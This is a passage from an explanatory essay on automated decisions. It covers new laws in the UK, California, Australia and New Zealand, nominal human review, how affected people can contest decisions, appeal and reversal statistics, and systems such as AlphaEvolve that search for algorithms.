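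| New Zealand, social security amendments | Yes, under specified provisions | Review the decision if the person asks | Applies since 1 July 2026 |

The UK kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU, and in 2025 Parliament replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision is now solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, which puts into statute an idea that EU regulators had to put into guidelines. Anyone applying the test must also consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

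The Act also makes automation easier, because a British lender no longer needs one of the three exceptions unless it uses sensitive data. It must still have a lawful reason for using the data, tell the applicant about the decision, and let her comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Companies therefore have less reason to present a token human review as a human decision, which the Act has also made harder to do.

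### California's corroboration rule

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, covers only discipline and dismissal at work. An employer may not discipline or dismiss a worker based solely on an automated system's output, and if the employer relies primarily on that output, a human must corroborate it first. The governor signed the bill on 30 September 2026, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to *No Robo Bosses Act*, a blog essay by SmarterArticles (2026).

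Because of the word "primarily", the California duty applies even when a manager makes the final decision. Under Article 22, a company that involves a manager can argue that the rule does not apply. To avoid the duty in California, an employer must also show that the software was not its main reason for the decision.

The reviewer may not have to investigate much, however. The California Legislature's analysis of an earlier version of the bill describes an "independent investigation" by the reviewer. In the version that lawmakers passed, according to the law firm CDF Labor Law (2026), the reviewer can corroborate the output with the data used to produce it or with other relevant information, such as personnel files, peer reviews or witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer is not allowed to use it.

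A warehouse might measure how long each worker's scanner is idle and use software that recommends dismissing a man whose scanner was idle for 40 minutes. A reviewer who checks the log would find 40 idle minutes, which supports the recommendation. The log would not show that the man was helping an injured colleague, but the reviewer could learn this by interviewing a witness. A strict court might call the output "incomplete" if it ignored the reason for the pause, but the reviewer would first have to suspect that there was a reason.

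The example resembles a real dispute. In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon told the US labour relations board that the company's system "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" for poor productivity without input from supervisors. Amazon later denied that the system dismissed people automatically and said that supervisors could override it. About 300 full-time workers at one Baltimore warehouse had lost their jobs for inefficiency in roughly a year, but choosing between the two accounts would require knowing how often supervisors intervened, which that figure doesn't show.

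Enforcement is also modest. SmarterArticles reports penalties of up to $500 per violation, which only public authorities can pursue, so a dismissed worker can't sue under the Act. The governor had vetoed a broader bill in October 2025 because its notification requirements covered even harmless tools. To win his signature, the legislature dropped advance notice, so workers will learn about the software only after an employer has used it against them.

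### Australia: judgement written down in advance

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. A bill changing the law behind the scheme became Act No. 66 of 2026 on 20 August, according to abilityNEWS (2026), a newsletter for the disability sector. One part of the Act lets the head of the agency that runs the scheme arrange for computer programs to take administrative action, including "evaluative determinations".

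The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), which describes the bill as amended in July, defines these as exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. The department's summary of the Senate's later amendments, *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), lists none on automation.

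By 2024, Australian statutes already contained 46 provisions that let a computer make decisions. But explicit permission to automate discretionary decisions appeared to be new, according to Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*. They use a hypothetical benefit to show when a decision requires discretion. If everyone listed as a citizen in a database qualifies, a program only has to look up a name, but if the benefit is for citizens who would otherwise be at risk of poverty, someone has to judge that risk.

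According to the department, a program may make an evaluative determination only after the head of the agency has turned it into a rule. The agency head must specify circumstances that a computer can recognise objectively and the result that must always follow from them. In the department's example, circumstances A to D always lead to "yes" and E to H always lead to "no". A case that fits none of them goes to a human. The program might approve a cheap piece of equipment if it is on an approved list and fits the person's existing plan.

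Some of these determinations need very little judgement. For example, the agency may pay a claim only if it is "satisfied" that the claim arrived in time. Being satisfied is a state of mind, so this counts as an evaluative determination, but a program can check whether the claim was on time by comparing two dates.

The arrangement still changes what counts as a human decision, because the law treats the program's action as the agency head's own. In effect, one official decides once, in advance, for everyone whose case matches the rule. The law gives this design choice the same status as a reviewer's decision, even though no reviewer considers any of the cases individually.

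The referral to a human is the weak point. It protects people whose cases fall outside the listed circumstances, but an unusual case can match them perfectly. Suppose the rule rejects every late claim, and one claimant was late because she was unconscious in hospital. The program would reject her claim without referring it to a human at this stage, unless whoever wrote the rule had anticipated that a claimant might be in hospital.

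The agency has a practical reason to automate: it processes over 660,000 claims a day. If each took an employee one minute, they would take 11,000 hours a day. For now, the listed provisions mainly concern claims, payments and the grouping of supports in people's existing plans. But the minister can add others by an instrument that Parliament may disallow. To add evaluative determinations, the minister needs only to be satisfied that doing so is "appropriate". The department is considering adding decisions about whether applicants meet the age and residency requirements.

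The head of the agency can replace a result that is not "correct or preferable". In the bill as introduced, only the head could do so, and Brennan and colleagues predicted a backlog at the top of the agency while staff who spotted mistakes had no power to fix them. They also noted that the head had no duty to consider every request. Under a separate clause, a program's action remains valid even if the agency failed to take reasonable steps to make sure it was lawful, although people can still ask a court to examine it. The department defends this clause by arguing that uncertainty about thousands of daily payments would be disruptive.

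Lawmakers added some scrutiny in July. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) describes an independent review of the whole reform in 2029 and a duty to publish certain arrangements at least seven days before they start. Seven days is hardly enough time to test a rule on past cases and persuade the agency to change it.

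### New Zealand: any decision under a specified provision

New Zealand's Parliament passed the Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill under urgency in late May 2026, without public submissions. New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026) page records its assent on 4 June. The Act lets the Ministry of Social Development approve an automated system "to make any decision" or exercise any power under specified provisions, with appropriate safeguards, according to 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026).

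The bill's explanatory note describes an automated decision as one with "no substantial human involvement". The British definition is similar but serves a different purpose. It places extra duties on companies that make such decisions, whereas the New Zealand ministry needed legal authority to make them and now has much more of it.

The ministry plans to automate less than the law allows. In Work and Income's *Modernising our processes* (2026), it promises to automate only decisions with clear criteria and no discretion, such as renewing a jobseeker's benefit when all the conditions are met. It will tell people when software has made a decision, and a person will handle any review they request. It also rules out generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. According to an official notice, the first use of the new power, starting on 1 July 2026, is in regular reviews of two benefits for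 people who care for children whose parents can't.

A decision without discretion can still go wrong. The ministry will write to caregivers 25 working days before a child's eighteenth birthday to ask whether the child is still in education and financially dependent on them. If it receives no information, it automatically excludes the child from the caregiver's payments. A program can reliably detect that nobody replied, but not whether the child has left school or the letter went to an old address.

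Critics see the breadth of the power as the main danger. Menéndez March (2026), in *Government clears the way to automate decisions about people's survival*, a statement for the opposition Green Party, warned that the power covers "any and all decisions on benefits". The charity CCS Disability Action, in *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* (2026), said the government expects to pay NZ$55 million less in benefits over four years because of the change. Lower spending could come from fewer overpayments or from people losing money they are owed, and the total doesn't separate the two.

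New Zealand's general law also offers less protection than Europe's. Its Privacy Act, unlike the GDPR, has no specific protection against automated decisions, as the Office of the Privacy Commissioner (2025) pointed out during earlier reforms. The ministry's promises therefore matter more than they would in Europe, and a later government could abandon any that are not in the Act.

### The incentive to add a nominal reviewer

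A rule that applies only to "solely" automated decisions gives institutions a reason to involve a person who does very little. The bank that refuses 200 applicants a day has a strong reason to do so.

A loan officer who spends 15 seconds on each of 200 refusals a day needs 50 minutes. If courts accept this as human involvement, Article 22 does not apply, and the bank has no duty under it to offer anyone human intervention. If the bank instead admits that its software decides, it must qualify for an exception and provide a human reviewer for every applicant who asks. At ten minutes per review, this would take seven hours if 42 applicants asked, while reviewing all 200 refusals would take more than 33 hours.

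The nominal reviewer is the cheapest of these arrangements for the bank and the worst for the applicant with the payroll letter. He won't read her letter in 15 seconds, but if the bank openly automated the decision, she could insist that a person read it. On a literal reading of "solely", the objection is therefore correct, and the rule can leave people worse off than open automation with a right to human intervention.

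European regulators and the Amsterdam judges rejected the literal reading. The National Law Review likewise warns businesses that routine approval is unlikely to be enough. A bank that relied on a 15-second check would be taking a legal risk.

That risk depends on whether anyone finds out. An applicant can't tell from a signed letter how long the person named on it spent on her file. It took a court case to expose the weakness of Uber's review team, and the French drivers waited six years for a decision that a court may still overturn. Regulators could make evasion riskier by requiring institutions to record how long reviews take, what reviewers can see and what happens when they disagree with the software.

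Institutions may also sincerely believe that involving a human makes a system non-automated. When journalists asked about the tool Australia's disability agency planned to use to assess people's needs, a spokesperson said it was "not an automated system" because trained assessors would conduct the interviews. Under the announced plan, assessors could not change the funding the tool produced and could only ask for a new assessment with different inputs. Brennan and colleagues replied that a human makes a process less automated only if that person has real power over the outcome.

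Changing what triggers the law would help more than strictly enforcing the word "solely". California's "primarily" is better because an employer can't avoid the law just by adding a human signature, but it gives employers a new reason to describe the software as one factor among many. The AI Act's classification avoids both problems because a recruitment system can be high-risk even when a human formally chooses whom to hire.

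A data protection law could follow the same principle and give everyone subject to a significant decision based on a score the same right to a human response, whether or not a reviewer had already approved the decision. A bank could not then avoid the duty to respond by adding a nominal reviewer. But a bank whose loan officers had carefully considered every file would sometimes have to consider a file again.

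## How affected people can contest a decision

A right to a human response helps the woman who wants a car loan only if she can use it. She has to learn that the bank has made a decision about her, find out why, add facts that the bank lacks, and reach somebody with the power to change the result. The change must also come in time to do her some good. Suppose that four in five people with a good case get through each of these five steps:

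0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

Two-thirds of them would fail somewhere along the way, even though every step works for most of the people who reach it.

### Learning that there was a decision

A borrower who is refused a loan knows about the refusal, but a job applicant whom software ranks 400th may never hear from the employer. Parents could not object to being on the Dutch tax authority's blacklists because the lists were secret.

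Some people know the result but not that software produced it. In Europe, the right to human intervention under Article 22 of the GDPR depends on how the institution reached its decision, so someone who assumes an official read her file may not realise she has this right.

Some people have no decision to appeal. For example, someone who gives up halfway through an online form never receives a refusal.

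### Reasons: a phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused to give a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated assessment by the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a blog commentary on the case, the customer's credit score was good, so the score alone could not explain the refusal.

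An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not giving the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved", or an adequate explanation of why it couldn't. But the ruling did not make clear what the company had to disclose, so the court responsible for enforcing it asked the EU's Court of Justice.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what a company must tell a person about an automated decision (C-203/22). According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have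 changed the result.

For the car loan, the bank could meet this standard by sending the applicant her three features and the points for each. A lender that uses thousands of features would have more trouble.

Companies can still claim that part of an explanation is a trade secret, as the German credit agency SCHUFA did with the weights in its scores. But they must now show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much of it the person may see. A country can't have a general rule that trade secrets always override the right to an explanation.

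The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025) gives people a right to understand a refusal, but it does not entitle them to the phone contract. The judgment came three years after the Austrian court referred its questions in February 2022, and the case then went back to Austria for a decision.

### What would have changed the result

In 2018, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations, which tell people how different data would have changed the result. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, describes this as a move from making the system transparent to answering the practical question of what would need to change.

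A counterfactual explanation is the list of features x′ that is closest to the applicant's own list x and still gets the loan under the bank's formula f:

choose x′ to minimise the distance between x and x′, so that f(x′) ≥ 50

Her present score is 32 + 28 − 15 = 45. Any one of these changes would have been enough:

- $500 more income a month: 37 + 28 − 15 = 50
- Three more months in her job: 32 + 34 − 15 = 51
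- No late payment: 32 + 28 − 0 = 60

The bank could tell her this without disclosing its formula. It would only have to run the formula on altered lists and report which ones passed, so the method also works for models that nobody can interpret.

Which change is "smallest" depends on how the designers measure distance. An extra $500 is 16% of her income, while three months is 21% of her time in the job, so the pay rise is the smaller change by percentage. But it is much harder for her to get, since she only has to wait for the three months to pass. An explanation that lists several options is therefore more useful than one that gives only the mathematically smallest change.

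She can't follow the third option, because she can't undo the late payment, but it tells her what to contest. If she can persuade the bank to disregard the late payment because her employer's payroll system failed, she gets the loan now. If she earned only $2,100 a month, winning that argument would bring her to 49, which is too low for the loan.

The main objection is that people may be unable to follow the advice, or may follow it and end up worse off. Suppose she takes the suggestion about income and finds a new job that pays $3,700 a month. She now has no months in her present job:

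37 + 0 − 15 = 22

She did what the bank recommended and lost 23 points. The formula treats income and time in a job as separate, but for her, changing one changed the other. Ji lists later research that tries to fix this by limiting advice to things a person controls, requiring a realistic path to the new result, and accounting for such causes and effects.

Advice can also go out of date. If she waits three months and reaches 51, but the bank has meanwhile raised its threshold to 55, it will refuse her again. The bank could promise to apply the old rule for six months to anyone who follows its advice, though it would then have to make some loans it now considers too risky. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, whose philosophical work Ji cites, set a similar standard in saying that people should be able to reliably reverse unfavourable decisions in a range of circumstances.

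Ji also objects that such advice takes the goal for granted and ignores how a person came to want it. This objection matters more when software is steering someone towards a career than when someone needs a car. A more pressing problem for the borrower is that she learns how to satisfy the bank's rule but not whether the rule is a good one.

### Adding facts: South Africa's relief grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults who could not support themselves during the pandemic, and has extended it ever since. It now pays R370 (about US$23) a month, less than half of what the government estimates a person needs for food.

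In the High Court judgment on the grant, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Twala (2025) describes how the social security agency, SASSA, checks who qualifies. It compares applicants with government databases, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. It also asks each applicant's bank how much money the applicant received that month. If the deposits total more than R624, the applicant gets nothing.

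Both sides in the case accepted that the databases were unreliable because the government did not update them regularly. People remained on them after their circumstances changed. The government argued that applicants should keep their own entries up to date, an argument the judge called "absurd". The government had shifted the work of correcting official records to the people those records harmed, much as Robodebt left claimants to disprove debts the department had calculated.

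The bank check can give the wrong result even when the bank's records are accurate, because it counts every deposit as income. For example, if a woman with no income receives R700 from her sister to buy school shoes and a uniform for a nephew, she is R76 over the limit and SASSA refuses her the grant.

She could appeal within 90 days, but only online and only with the evidence in her application. The tribunal would therefore see the same R700 and have no way to learn about the uniform. Its members had the formal power to overturn the refusal, but people who apply the same rule to the same facts will usually reach the same answer as the software. During the hearing, the government conceded that this appeal was too narrow.

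Many people dropped out before they could contest a decision. In April 2022, new regulations made applications online-only and tightened the conditions, including lowering the income limit from R595 to R350. Applications fell from over 15.8 million in March to just over 8.1 million in April, and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. SASSA approved about 69% of applications in both months, so almost all of the drop in approvals came from the drop in applications. The figures don't show how many people could not use the online system and how many no longer qualified. After a lawsuit, the government raised the income limit to R624 that August. By March 2023, applications were back up to 14 million, but SASSA approved only 8.3 million of them, or 59%.

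On 23 January 2025, Judge Leonard Twala ruled that the online-only rule, the database checks, the bank checks and the ban on new evidence were all unconstitutional. He corrected the ban by deleting "not" from the regulation, which had said that people who appeal "may not" submit new evidence. He also held that "income" means regular money from work, business or investments, and that "financial support" means regular payments to which a person has a legal right, so a sister's R700 would count as neither.

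Judge Twala concluded that the government kept using these checks to hold down the number of recipients and save money. The government had estimated that more than 18.3 million people qualified but had budgeted for only 10.5 million. The organisations that brought the case cited an estimate that the system falsely rejected 35% of eligible claimants, or 4.5 million people. The judge found that the checks excluded many eligible people but did not say how many.

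The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Roberts (2026) reports the arguments in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*. Counsel for the social development department said that the online system let it reach 15 million people a month, which its staff could never do by hand, and that payments would stop if the court made it redesign the checks. Treasury objected mainly to the expense, which allAfrica's *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* puts at up to R139 billion a year.

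Jason Brickhill, counsel for the organisations, replied that people file a million appeals a month and lose 99% of them, which he called "a massive red flag". But if a tribunal mostly repeats the original checks, it will reject nearly every appeal whether the first decisions were right or wrong. The 99% loss rate is therefore a sign that the appeals don't test the decisions, but it is weak evidence of how many decisions were mistaken.

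The department's argument about scale is a strong reason not to have staff assess every application, but a weaker reason not to let refused applicants explain a deposit. If officials spent ten minutes on each of a million appeals a month, they would need about 167,000 hours, the work of roughly 1,000 full-time employees. That is expensive but possible, and more accurate checks should reduce the number of appeals.

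The court reserved judgment. The social development department has since told Parliament that it can't finalise its plans for a permanent income support policy until the court rules, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. About eight million people receive the grant, which the government has extended until March 2028. Brickhill told the court in August that people still could not walk into any SASSA office and ask for help, although the agency had tried out kiosks in some offices.

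### Why reversal rates are not error rates

American health insurance seems to have the opposite problem, because most people who appeal win. Private insurers offer Medicare Advantage plans as an alternative to Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older and disabled Americans. These plans often require prior authorization, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before the patient receives it.

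Medicare Advantage insurers made 52.8 million prior authorization decisions in 2024 and denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those. That is roughly 380,000 reversals, while about 3.6 million denials were not appealed.

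The newest figures, for 2025, cover only the six largest insurers. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that these insurers denied 12% of standard, non-urgent requests and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed. The change from 2024 doesn't show a trend, because the two sets of figures cover different insurers and requests. Neither set shows which denials relied on software.

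People who appeal may have unusually strong cases, or doctors willing to help them, so the reversal of about 80% of appealed denials in 2024 doesn't mean that 80% of all denials were wrong. A reversal also doesn't always mean the insurer made a mistake. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later.

Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 denials and people appeal 10% of them. If the insurer reverses 80% of those 10,000, it corrects 8,000 denials. Nobody looks again at the other 90,000. If 20% of them were also wrong, 18,000 wrong denials remain, more than twice as many as the appeals corrected.

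The same reversal rate is compatible with very different error rates. The table assumes that the insurer decides every appeal correctly:

| Wrong denials among the 90,000 never appealed | Wrong denials that remain | Error rate for all 100,000 | Share of wrong denials corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,500 | 12.5% | 64% |
| 20% | 18,000 | 26% | 31% |
| 80% | 72,000 | 80% | 10% |

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used software called nH Predict to predict how long patients would need rehabilitation. In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a lawsuit that began in November 2023, families of patients who had died alleged that UnitedHealth used the software in place of doctors' judgement and knew that it was wrong 90% of the time. They based the 90% on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. They also alleged that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

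If both allegations about appeals were true, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The error rate could then be anywhere from 0.18%, if all the unappealed denials were right, to nearly 100%, if they were all wrong. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed several of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract to continue. Judges assume at that stage that the alleged facts are true, so the ruling did not decide whether the software was inaccurate or whether it made the coverage decisions. UnitedHealth denies that the software made those decisions.

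An insurer could measure its error rate by having independent doctors re-examine a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed. If they checked 1,000 and found 200 wrong, the error rate among unappealed denials would be about 20%, give or take 2.5 percentage points. The insurer could also look for other denials that resembled the faulty ones and correct those before anyone complained.

### An independent reviewer, and a result in time

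In Medicare Advantage, the insurer first reviews its own denial. If it upholds the denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, so the patient doesn't need to know that this stage exists. Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed in 2025. The share was lower in two other American insurance markets that have no automatic outside medical review: 47% in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43% in the federal marketplace for individual insurance.

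According to KFF, the US health department's inspector general suggests that insurers may review their denials more carefully when they know an outsider will check them. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because reversal rates within Medicare Advantage in 2024 ranged from 51% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene, although both faced the same independent review.

Even a successful appeal can come too late. Large insurers typically answer a standard request within about a day, but the figures they must publish don't include how long appeals take. A patient who leaves a rehabilitation centre because her insurer has stopped paying can't recover the weeks of therapy she missed, even if the insurer later admits its mistake. If the car loan applicant gets her loan after two months, she still doesn't get back the wages she lost while she had no car.

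In South Africa, between 10% and 15% of successful applicants received no money in a given month, which the government blamed on early problems and incorrect bank details. Twala ruled that the failure to pay was unlawful. The government asked for about two years to fix this, but he gave it four months to produce plans because the case concerned people who did not know where their next meal would come from. The appeal has already taken most of the two years the government requested.

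An agency could protect people from such delays by paying them while it considers their appeals. If SASSA paid R370 to each of a million people who appealed in a month, it would spend R370 million, some of it on people who did not qualify. The payments would also encourage more appeals, since even a hopeless one would bring in a month's grant. The agency could instead pay only people who submit new evidence, such as a sister's message about the school uniform.

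## How algorithms write other algorithms

An appeal might persuade the bank to excuse the applicant's late payment, but the bank will still take 15 points off every other late payer's score. A designer chose that number, but software could choose it instead, or write the whole formula. In 2017, people worried that humans would then be left out of the process.

Every procedure in which software writes an algorithm has the same general form:

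choose p from P so that h(p) is as high as possible

Here p is a candidate program, P is the set of programs the software may consider, and h is the evaluator, which scores each candidate. People choose P and h. As the methods have become more powerful, P has grown from a few similar formulas to almost anything a computer can run, so the software has had more to decide.

### From a points table to automated model choice

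The bank's points table involves no search. The designers wrote the formula and all its numbers, so P contains a single program and the computer only does the arithmetic.

With machine learning, the designers might fix the formula's shape but leave its numbers open:

score = a × income + b × months in job − c × late payments

The software tries different values of a, b and c on past loans and keeps the ones whose scores best match who repaid. It might find that a late payment should count for 9 points instead of 15. People still supply the features, the past loans, the target variable and the shape of the formula, which limits what the software can find. If late payments matter less for people with high incomes, no choice of a, b and c can reflect that.

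Automated machine learning, or AutoML, also lets the software choose the type of model and its settings. Neural architecture search does this for the structure of a neural network, such as the number of layers and the connections between them. Suppose the bank's designers list four types of model, each with three settings that can take five values. That makes 4 × 5³ = 500 candidates. The software fits each one to some of the past loans, tests it on others and keeps the best. It can't choose a type of model that isn't on the list. The designers also need a third set of loans for a final check, because the best score among 500 candidates is usually partly due to luck.

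### Searching over whole programs

Genetic programming doesn't use such a list. The software starts with a pool of programs, changes parts of them or swaps parts between them, runs the new programs and keeps the ones that score best. After many rounds, the pool may contain a program that no person would have thought of. But people have to write the rules for changing and combining programs. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) points out that these rules are hard to design and may miss important features of the problem.

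*AutoML-Zero* (2020) describes a search that started with empty programs and built a machine-learning method from simple operations. It changed programs at random and periodically selected the best. On data the researchers had generated with small neural networks, the search arrived at neural networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network in small steps to reduce its errors. When the researchers started the search from an existing algorithm, it adapted that algorithm to the task. For example, when programs needed to learn faster, the search produced ones that shrank their learning steps over time, a technique engineers already used.

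The software chose both the model and how it learned, while people supplied the tasks, the basic operations and the evaluator. Gradient descent was already known, so the experiment showed that such a search was possible but did not show that it could beat human designers.

Stronger evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, such as points in a video game. An update rule determines how the program changes after each experience. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes an attempt to have software discover these rules, which researchers had found by hand over many years.

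Five years later, a Google DeepMind team published a machine-discovered update rule, Disco57, in *Nature*. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the paper, programs that learned with Disco57 averaged 13.86 on a benchmark of Atari games, leaving out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. This was better than programs using earlier rules designed by people. Disco57 also worked on benchmarks not used to discover it, including the dungeon game NetHack. A second rule, Disco103, was discovered using a more varied set of environments and did better still.

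In *disco rl* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), the researchers had to study the finished rule to learn what it did. They report that it makes predictions about upcoming events, such as large rewards, which capture something earlier rules did not. They suggest that automated methods may lead the design of such algorithms in future. People had still chosen the environments, and each game came with a score that defined success, whereas in a benefits office someone would have to create that score.

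### Language models that propose programs

Most random changes to a program break it. A language model trained on large amounts of code can suggest changes that are more likely to work, so researchers began to use such models in place of handwritten rules for altering programs.

FunSearch, from Google DeepMind, pairs a language model with an automatic evaluator, because such models often produce plausible but wrong answers. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) reports that FunSearch improved on the best known results for important mathematical problems. FunSearch could rewrite only one function of up to about 20 lines, and it needed millions of suggestions from the model.

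AlphaEvolve, its successor, can rewrite whole files with hundreds of lines, and thousands of suggestions are enough. Before a run, the user writes the evaluator, supplies a starting program and labels the parts of the code that the system may change. The starting program must run, but it can be very crude. In simplified form, the system then repeats this cycle:

```
repeat until the budget runs out:
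    parent, examples = choose programs from the database
    prompt = task + parent + examples + their marks
    change = language model's answer to the prompt
    child = parent with the change applied
    marks = evaluator(child)
    store child and marks in the database
return the program with the best marks
```

In an example from the paper, the parent is an image classifier that labels 86.2% of images correctly. The prompt contains its code and scores, along with an earlier version that was 79.6% accurate. The language model responds with an edit that adds layers to the network and changes how it trains. The system applies the edit, and the evaluator trains and tests the new classifier. The result goes into the database, where it can serve as a parent or an example in later cycles.

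Evaluating a single candidate program can take about 100 hours of computing time, so the user can set easier tests that it must pass first. The database keeps a variety of programs, because a search that always builds on the current best one can get stuck.

No step inside the loop requires a person. The paper's overview diagram assigns the question "What?" to the human and "How?" to AlphaEvolve. In practice, people often can't answer "What?" in advance. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve, found that the experts spent many months discovering constraints they had not stated and working out what to reward.

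### What AlphaEvolve found

Its best-known result is about multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The ordinary method for two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 grid of 2 × 2 blocks, so using his method on the grid and again on the blocks takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, compared with 64 by the ordinary method.

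AlphaEvolve produced a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. Saving one multiplication sounds trivial, but larger matrices can be divided into blocks again and again, and the saving applies each time. For two matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, there are five levels of blocks:

(48 / 49)⁵ ≈ 0.90

The new method therefore needs about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's for matrices of that size.

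A program that AlphaEvolve had improved found the 48-step method. AlphaEvolve started with a standard program for finding such methods and improved it through 15 changes. Novikov and colleagues report improvements for 14 matrix sizes. For some sizes, adding their own ideas to the starting program helped.

Anyone can check that a multiplication method gives the right answer, so outsiders did not have to trust Google. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas and Pernet, 2025) turns AlphaEvolve's result into a version that needs no complex numbers, and *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) gives a more accurate variant. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20%.

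The data-centre result is closer to an institution's daily decisions. Google's scheduler, Borg, has to choose a machine for each computing job. A machine that runs out of memory can't accept more jobs, even if its processors are mostly idle. AlphaEvolve produced a short formula for ranking machines:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory. Machine A has 4 processors and 16 GB free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Machine B has 20 processors and 10 GB free, so c is 0.1, m is 0.8 and the score is about −9. The formula ranks A higher. On B, the job would leave 18 processors free but only 2 GB of memory for them to share.

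The evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads. Google tested the formula on recent workloads that the search had not used, then introduced it throughout its data centres. On average it recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources, which would otherwise sit unused. Software can write code that people understand, and the engineers preferred this formula to a neural network partly because they could read and debug it.

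A bad formula could also have done only limited damage, because it ranked machines that Borg had already determined could run each job. The designers had set this limit before the search began.

AlphaEvolve also made part of the software that trains Gemini, Google's family of language models, 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so it slightly sped up the training of its own language model.

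### Replications and successors

These results came from Google, which had not released AlphaEvolve's code. Other groups have since built open versions, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that another open version matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) claims ten records for fitting circles into a shape, at a total cost of $28. Its system is a single script that prompts a language model for one change at a time and keeps no database of past programs.

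*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested simple methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 for each. One method prompted a language model for a batch of programs, then repeatedly showed it a random selection of those that had run successfully, regardless of their scores, and asked for more. This method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems and AlphaEvolve's published results on four, so much of the complexity of such systems may be unnecessary.

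AlphaEvolve did much better than the simple method on one of the other problems, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. It reached 593, while the simple method reached 438. Google probably spent more and gave its system more expert knowledge, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search method.

Human choices about the set-up mattered more than the choice of search method. On one problem, where lower is better, the best known value had been 0.3523, and every search method lowered it to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of mathematical functions, and every method reached 0.3482. Expert advice in the prompt also helped ShinkaEvolve, which found the best packing of circles in all three runs with the advice but in only one of three without it. Gideoni and colleagues conclude that people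 still design the search space, the domain knowledge and the evaluation, and that further progress depends mostly on these.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems, reports that a good formulation of a problem, or a mention of a relevant theorem, could decide whether the search succeeded or got stuck.

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs of four such agents. The most common kind of change only adjusted numbers, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score. About 30% of the lines the agents added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. A rising score therefore doesn't show that an agent has produced a new idea.

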